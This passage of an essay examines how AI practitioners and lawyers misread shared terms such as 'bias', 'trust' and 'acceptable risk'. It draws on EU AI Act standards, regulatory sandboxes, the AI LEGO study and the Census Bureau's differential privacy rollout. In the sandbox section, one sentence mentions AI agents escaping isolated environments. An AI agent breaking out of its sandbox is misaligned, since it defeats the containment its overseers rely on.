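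The survey counted the aspects that people recognised, but did not test whether they understood them as a lawyer would. A data scientist could tick "integrity and confidentiality" and mean something quite different by it. For example, Wang and colleagues note in their literature review that in law, the security of data mainly means protecting its confidentiality, integrity and availability, while technical writers on data quality often include wider privacy measures.

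The clearest sign that knowledge isn't enough comes from the answers about privacy-enhancing technologies, which are methods such as removing identifying details from data. Of the 148 respondents whose teams processed personal data, half knew about these methods, but only 41% of that half, or about 30 people, felt responsible for using them. When Wang and colleagues asked what motivated people to fix problems with data, the most common answer, from 68%, was the effect on the model's performance. People can know what a legal term means and still leave the work to somebody else, especially if it isn't part of their own targets. To address this, the paper recommends giving each project a named legal contact and each aspect of data quality a named owner.

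In a third study, *Making problems*, Moats, Holtrop and colleagues (2025) argue that clashes over what words mean can be useful because they make a team reconsider the problem it is trying to solve. Policy reports, by contrast, often treat agreement on words such as "fair" and "bias" as a condition for working together. The six researchers, whose backgrounds included law, philosophy, sociology and computer science, look back on their own project, which mapped the field of AI ethics using publication statistics, focus groups and close reading. They describe four moments when such a clash changed the project's direction, from how they framed the problem to how they presented the results.

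They add that friction is harder on some people than others, so a team that encourages it has to pay attention to how its members treat one another. A junior engineer who questions a senior lawyer's definition risks more than the lawyer does.

The argument fits a university project better than a launch review. Moats and colleagues themselves caution that their project was not typical, because they were studying the field and not building a system. They had no release date, and nobody lost a bonus when the question changed. A product team that has promised a customer delivery by Friday has a strong reason to treat the same clash as a delay. Still, such disagreement may be useful to a company. If the lawyer, the security engineer and the researcher give different answers about what "acceptable" covers, the company has probably found a hazard that none of them was going to check.

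These studies lack access to decisions as people make them. Masai's *Investigating AI Governance* describes a doctoral project that comes closer. A multinational financial company let the researcher examine its documents and interview the people who designed, developed and adopted two AI applications. The abstract describes the method but reports no findings yet. Such documents could show whether a reviewer who signed a form had asked what the other signatures meant.

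## Glossaries, standards, sandboxes and translators

When a company's lawyer and engineers mean different things by "acceptable", the easiest remedy is to write down a definition. Governments and researchers have tried more ambitious remedies, including European technical standards, programmes in which a regulator supervises a company's tests, shared product-planning software, and intermediaries who know both fields.

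### Glossaries

NIST's 2023 glossary of trustworthy AI collects definitions from many published sources and often lists several for the same term. ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terminology from 2022, is meant to give one agreed definition of each term. It defines bias as a systematic difference in how a system treats some objects, people or groups compared with others.

The ISO definition of bias wouldn't settle the argument over the screening tool. The researcher would say the tool treats qualified applicants from groups A and B alike. The lawyer would say it treats the groups differently, because it recommends a larger share of group A. Both could accept the definition, but they would then disagree about the meaning of "treats" instead of "bias".

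Several definitions of a term can coexist because each serves a purpose in its own document. The EU AI Act's definition of risk affects what a provider has to look for, while the definitions in NIST's security publications affect what a US agency has to protect. A company that wrote its own definition would still have to follow the Act. Its staff mainly need to know which definition a sentence uses. They could number the meanings, so that "robust (1)" means robust to a new form layout and "robust (2)" means robust to hidden text, and require the number in every compliance file. If a researcher then filed a report only under "robust (2)", readers would see that nothing had been filed under "robust (1)".

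The same approach can work for a whole discipline's view of a word. In *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI*, by Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues, a specialist from each of four fields explains what "trust" means in that field. Data scientists break it down into measurable properties, such as resistance to attack, and admit that the measurements capture only part of it. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann described trust as a decision to stop looking for more information and accept the risk of being let down. Philosophers usually add that the trusted person must be competent and willing, so a faulty machine can disappoint us but not betray us as a person can. They prefer to speak of relying on AI and trusting the people who build it. In the EU AI Act, trust is a condition for a single European market, although the word "trustworthiness" appears in only two of the binding provisions.

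Tropmann-Frick and colleagues want to keep all four meanings and treat trust as a "boundary concept", but they don't test whether reading the four accounts helps a team decide anything. Evidence that glossaries improve decisions is hard to find, and New York City's experience with bias audits is discouraging. The city defined the impact ratio with a formula, but more than half of the audits still contained a ratio that the formula can't produce.

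### How a law becomes a test

The AI Act relies on harmonised standards for the detail that its definitions leave out. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, describe three levels between the law and a test. Legislators write a duty in general terms, standards and secondary legislation explain what it means for particular technologies, and engineers turn that explanation into software requirements and tests. Article 15, for example, requires providers to make a system as resilient as possible to errors. A standard might require them to list the changes a system is likely to meet in use and measure its performance under each. The company would then re-enter its 500 old applications in the customer's new form and count how many suitable applicants the tool still recommends.

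Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these documents in their joint committee, JTC 21. National standards organisations send experts to it, many of them from companies. Members comment and vote on a draft at a stage called the enquiry, and normally vote again on the final text. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether the standard accurately reflects the Act and, if so, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a product that follows the standard benefits from a legal presumption of conformity. A provider may instead prove compliance another way.

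The committee is well behind schedule. The Commission originally asked for the standards by April 2025. The enquiry on the draft logging standard was due in February 2025 and began in May 2026, according to its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. The draft on cybersecurity reached the same stage more than eight months late, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. The delay is partly due to the need for experts from many countries to reach consensus. The subject is also harder than usual, because product standards have traditionally dealt with hazards such as heat or electric shock, while the AI Act also covers harm to fundamental rights.

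In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took what they called an exceptional and temporary measure. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they may skip the final vote if the result of the enquiry is positive, leaving comments from the enquiry for the next version. Companies get the text sooner, but the standard could give providers a presumption of conformity before the committee has answered objections it would normally have to answer first.

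A fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, counts 18 published documents from JTC 21 and 35 in development. The published ones include reports on data quality and environmental sustainability and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists. The four that matter most for the screening tool had reached these stages by late 2026:

| Subject | Stage | Expected publication |
|---|---|---|
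| Quality management (EN 18286) | In force as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026 | Published |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Enquiry since May 2026 | No date in the draft |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Enquiry since May 2026 | January 2027 |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | Enquiry since May 2026 | May 2027 |

Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the dates for quality management, and the title page of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the stage of the second draft. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* lists the quality management standard as published on 4 August, so it took 71 days to become a harmonised standard. At the same pace, the logging standard would become one in August 2027, less than four months before the duties for recruitment tools begin.

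The quality management standard covers how a provider organises its work and sets up, maintains and improves its procedures. A company that follows it has shown that it has a testing procedure, but not that its tool copes with a new form. A buyer who reads "complies with the harmonised standard for the EU AI Act" could easily expect the tool to cope with one, just as a buyer outside New York could misread "Passed NYC bias audit".

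### Can a threshold protect a right?

Critics doubt that any committee can turn a fundamental right into a number. Even for accuracy, the acceptable threshold depends on context. Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making*, point out that 99% accuracy in object detection may be fine for a security camera but unacceptable for a self-driving car that has to notice pedestrians. They add that a system can meet an established bias metric and still conflict with case law. An impact ratio does not show whether a rule that disadvantages a group is justified.

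The critics also worry about who chooses the number. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues cite research finding that participants in standards committees have very unequal resources, and that this may favour tests that are cheap, easy to repeat and convenient for the market over stronger protection of rights. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, has a file on JTC 21. It shows that a complainant writing a report on the process questioned the Commission in late 2024 and early 2025 about the committee's transparency and range of experts.

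Defenders of standards can reply that a standard can tell providers what to measure, whom to consult and what to record, and leave thresholds to standards for particular sectors. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues favour something similar, a common core with room for adaptation. This answers the objection only partly, because the provider then decides how much is enough and has a stake in that decision.

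Numerical limits suit some of the duties better than others. A committee could reasonably set a maximum loss of recall when a customer changes its form, since nobody's rights depend on the reason for the loss. For differences between groups, it could instead require providers to publish the counts of qualified and recommended applicants in each group. Lawyers, and eventually courts, would still decide whether a difference is justified, using those figures.

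### Regulatory sandboxes

"Sandbox" has two meanings. To a security engineer it is an isolated environment for running software that might do damage, like the ones that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped from. In the AI Act, a regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a national authority supervises a company and gives it legal guidance while the company develops and tests an AI system. Every member state has to set up at least one, and a company could take part without using an isolated environment.

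If the company behind the screening tool joins a sandbox, it agrees a plan with the authority, runs its tests, shows the results and changes either the tool or the tests in response. It then receives written proof of participation and an exit report. If the authority thinks hidden text belongs in the test plan, the company learns this before release, when adding a test takes a few days' work. In an ordinary launch review, the lawyer may see only the finished file.

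Deckenbrunnen and colleagues use an idea from Charlotte Lee, who studies how people work together, to explain what could happen in these meetings. In 2007 Lee criticised the concept of boundary objects for assuming that the shared thing already has a structure, as a bird has features that collectors and zoologists both recognise. "Sufficient robustness" has no such features. People who have to agree on it need what Lee calls boundary negotiating artifacts, which are documents, models or procedures that they create and revise to settle a meaning. Grinnell's form spared the collectors from discussing evolution with the museum, whereas a sandbox plan is meant to make the company and the authority discuss what counts as enough, since they can't complete it without doing so.

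One proposal for such an artifact is the Sandbox Configurator, in which lawyers, engineers and sector specialists write their requirements and test aims into a single machine-readable file. Each group sees the results on its own dashboard. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues suggest that the participants have begun to agree on a meaning when the file changes very little from one round to the next. This sign is useful but ambiguous, since the file also stops changing when the authority's staff can't follow the engineers and give up. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues acknowledge that a gap in technical expertise can undermine regulation, and that nobody has yet established whether Lee's concept applies to regulators.

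Landa-Oregi and colleagues, from the same Luxembourg group, then developed a tool for sandboxes over three rounds. They first described the idea to ten people at a technology conference, and only the technical ones really understood it. In the second round they showed a working demonstrator to 40 people at an AI festival and 60 at a workshop with national authorities. Participants found it too focused on technical users, and several said that many companies wouldn't know which legal category their system belonged to. The third version added checklists that require no programming and a form for describing the system. About 70 people saw it at the next edition of the technology conference, and both technical and non-technical users liked it.

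The reactions show that a tool engineers find obvious may mean little to a regulator, and that a demonstration reveals this quickly, but not that the tool helps anyone agree on what a requirement means. Landa-Oregi and colleagues collected their feedback from demonstrations and discussions, not from use in a working sandbox, and they leave the qualitative evaluation for future work. Confidentiality agreements prevent them from publishing quotations or case details. They conclude that the main problem in sandboxes is a lack of shared understanding, not a lack of information, but feedback from half-hour demonstrations can't confirm that.

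Authorities have wide discretion over how they run sandboxes, so two countries could settle on different meanings of "sufficient robustness". Landa-Oregi and colleagues cite a European Parliament warning that providers may deliberately choose the less strict sandbox.

### AI LEGO

Companies can try similar tools without a regulator. For *AI LEGO*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first interviewed eight people who build AI products in the United States: four developers, two product managers and two designers. All eight thought someone technical should draft the plan for a new system, because others overestimate what a model can do. But five described problems when the plan went to colleagues without technical training, who couldn't tell from it how the developers had made their choices or where the risks were.

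Wu and colleagues built a tool that divides a plan into blocks for stages such as choosing the data, training the model and testing it. The developer fills in each block by answering a question. Colleagues then use a checklist to review the blocks and judge, for example, whether the performance measures are enough to call the system a success. A fuller version also lets them invent people whom the system might affect, and a language model lists concerns those people might have.

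To test it, Wu and colleagues put 18 practitioners into six teams, each with a developer, a product manager and a designer. The developers drafted plans for systems modelled on real AI incidents, and the other two looked for design choices that could cause harm. Every team worked with both versions of the tool and with Google Docs plus an existing worksheet for identifying harms. The 12 managers and designers found these numbers of problems on average:

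| | Google Docs and worksheet | AI LEGO, checklist only | AI LEGO with invented people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems found per person | 1.9 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| Median likelihood of the harm (scale of 1 to 4) | 2 | 3 | 3.25 |

Two of the researchers rated the harms without knowing which tool participants had used to find them. They rated those found with AI LEGO as more likely to occur, but the study detected no difference in severity.

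This is better evidence than exists for most remedies, because the study compares the tool with a reasonable alternative. But the participants didn't know one another and worked in separate video calls, so nobody had to persuade a colleague or answer an objection. Each plan took about 15 minutes, and no developer had to change a product afterwards. The study therefore measures how many problems people notice, but not whether a company would act on them. No team included a lawyer or security engineer. A lawyer might find the blocks helpful, or might object to an editable record of every harm the company thought of before release.

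One designer remarked that the tool looks for faults and wondered who in the organisation would want that. Wu and colleagues also concede that developers don't always welcome feedback, and they suggest trials in real companies.

### What the Census Bureau published

A shared object can be public, detailed and accurate and still fail to help the people who need it. The US Census Bureau found this out when it changed how it protects people's privacy. Federal law requires the Bureau to keep individual answers confidential. For decades it did so with techniques such as swapping some households' data between places, and didn't reveal how much this distorted the figures. Ruobin Gong's *Transparent Privacy is Principled Privacy* (2020) recounts how the Bureau then used public data to attack its own tables from the 2010 census, and correctly reconstructed information on as much as 17% of the US population.

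In 2017 the Bureau announced that it would use differential privacy for the 2020 census. The method adds random noise to statistics before publication. It limits how much any one person's data can affect the result:

P(result | data with the person) ≤ e^ε × P(result | data without the person)

The same limit applies with the two data sets exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, including a person changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most about 1.1, so the result reveals almost nothing about them. If ε is 5, the factor can reach about 148. In the simplest version of the method, the average error in a single count is 1/ε, so with an ε of 0.1 a count is off by ten people on average. That hardly matters in a city with 40,000 children, but it makes the figure for a village with 40 unreliable.

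A privacy researcher sees ε as a guarantee, while a county planner sees it as an error in the number of school places. Even inside the Census Bureau, few people had the right experience. *Issues Encountered Deploying Differential Privacy* (Garfinkel, Abowd and Powazek, 2018) reports that no ready-made method existed for applying differential privacy to a national census, and that an earlier system the Bureau had run since 2008 had done surprisingly little to prepare it.

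The Bureau was unusually open about the new method. *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (2020) describes how the Bureau released the program from its 2018 trial, including 62,572 lines of Python code, and in October 2019 republished data from the 2010 census with the new protection added, so that outsiders could see the effect. The Bureau also published data quality measures several times as the design changed.

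Amina Abdu, Lauren Chambers, Deirdre Mulligan and Abigail Jacobs studied this effort. In their 2024 paper, republished online in *The Role of Boundary Objects in New Tech Adoption*, they conclude that outsiders can take a meaningful part in such a change only if people with different kinds of expertise mediate it with carefully designed boundary objects. One of their lessons is headed "Beware objects without experts". Anyone could inspect the method once its code was published, but only somebody who could read both the program and the mathematics could tell what it would do to a village.

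The republished 2010 data were probably more useful, because anyone who had worked with the old figures could compare them with the new ones. Organisations representing Native American, Latino and Asian American communities published analyses of the effect on their members. Critics also had objections that no explanation would have removed. States use these figures to draw electoral districts, and Alabama sued over the method in 2021. The episode shows that openness alone didn't give most outsiders a say, but much of the dispute was over how much accuracy to give up for confidentiality.

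AI companies could repeat the mistake with their technical files. Authorities may ask for a high-risk system's test logs, but Landa-Oregi and colleagues report that those in some countries have little or no technical expertise in assessing AI.

### People who speak both languages

A person with interactional expertise could fill that gap, but acquiring it takes longer than a training day. Collins spent years among physicists before he could argue with the head of LIGO, and Conley needed three months in a genetics laboratory to gain her colleagues' confidence. A lawyer at the company behind the screening tool would have to sit in evaluation meetings for months, label some applications by hand and watch a few tests go wrong. The lawyer would need to be able to ask why the team reports accuracy instead of recall, understand the answer and raise an objection that the researchers take seriously.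 An engineer learning the lawyer's language would have to follow several cases from the first facts to the written advice, and should then be able to say which missing fact would change the advice, such as whether the employer requires its recruiters to use the tool.

The company could easily test this before a review by asking the lawyer to write down what evidence would make the researcher withdraw approval, and then asking the researcher the same question. If the answers differ, the lawyer has learned the vocabulary but not how researchers judge a claim.

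For *Why Interdisciplinary Teams Fail*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2024) interviewed six clinicians and seven technical experts from two American university projects that were developing AI for speech therapy. The clinicians sorted patients' behaviour into categories that guide treatment, but the technical experts needed categories that a model could learn. Explaining a technical term often made matters worse, because specialists used other technical terms to do it.

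Concrete examples helped. One AI expert filled in part of a data set and sent it to the clinicians as a sample to follow. Another went back to the video and audio recordings, which showed things the written transcript had lost. The teams also relied on "knowledge brokers", members who knew enough about both fields to mediate. Yao and colleagues found that good brokers know where each field's knowledge ends, notice misunderstandings early, and explain points in words both sides understand. This usually means everyday language, because if a broker translates the clinicians' terms into the engineers' jargon, the clinicians can no longer check the translation.

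Noticing misunderstandings is the most important skill for dealing with false agreement. Yao and colleagues describe situations in which both groups wrongly believe they understand each other, so neither asks a question. A broker who knows that "model" means something different to a clinician can ask the question for them. One technical expert served the same purpose by routinely putting material that didn't fit the categories under "other" and asking the clinicians about it instead of deleting it.

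The study describes what brokers do and how their colleagues value them, but it doesn't compare teams with and without brokers. All the participants were academics who wanted their project to succeed. In a company, a broker may report to the head of engineering or the head of legal, and the other department may reasonably doubt that the broker is impartial. If everything passes through one translator, that person's mistakes also reach everyone, and the company loses the skill when the translator leaves.

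### In defence of vagueness

These remedies all try to make meanings clearer, and some people think this can happen too early. Legislators who disagree about how much risk to tolerate may all vote for the word "acceptable" but split over a figure. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues add that nobody can remove all legal uncertainty in advance, because AI changes faster than committees can write. They argue that some uncertainty is necessary because it gives companies and authorities room to work out what a requirement should mean. A standard that fixed the details too soon would need constant additions, and companies would treat it as a checklist instead of thinking about their product. They also cite a workshop on the AI Act's rules for human oversight, where participants complained that the requirements were vague but appreciated that this let several groups shape the result.

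A British collaboration shows how vagueness can help and where it starts to cause problems. According to *We have opened a can of worms* (2024), social scientists invited a team building software to detect misinformation to examine the work with them. Neither side knew the other's methods, and they deliberately began with a shared concern and no fixed goals. The data scientists agreed to join, which they might not have done if the invitation had listed the criticisms. Over about eight months of meetings, the group worked out how each technical choice could lead to unfair censorship or let false claims spread. But the software project had its own deadlines, and its first papers came out without these findings.

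By then, the open brief had become a problem because the technical work was going ahead without an answer. The same will happen with the AI Act. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues think uncertainty is useful only for a limited time and does not excuse deliberately vague requirements. From 2 December 2027, every provider of a recruitment tool in the EU will have to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, even if there is no risk management standard by then. Without a standard, each provider will decide alone what "acceptable" means, and it benefits from a lenient reading. Rejected applicants, who had no part in the negotiation, bear the consequences.

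A company can therefore keep a loose word in its general policy, where people still have time to argue about it, as long as the policy names the person who will decide what the word covers for each product and sets a date for that decision before testing begins. Otherwise, a phrase like "the residual risk is acceptable" ends up in the launch file without a definition a few days before release, when any signatory would have to delay the product to ask what it means.
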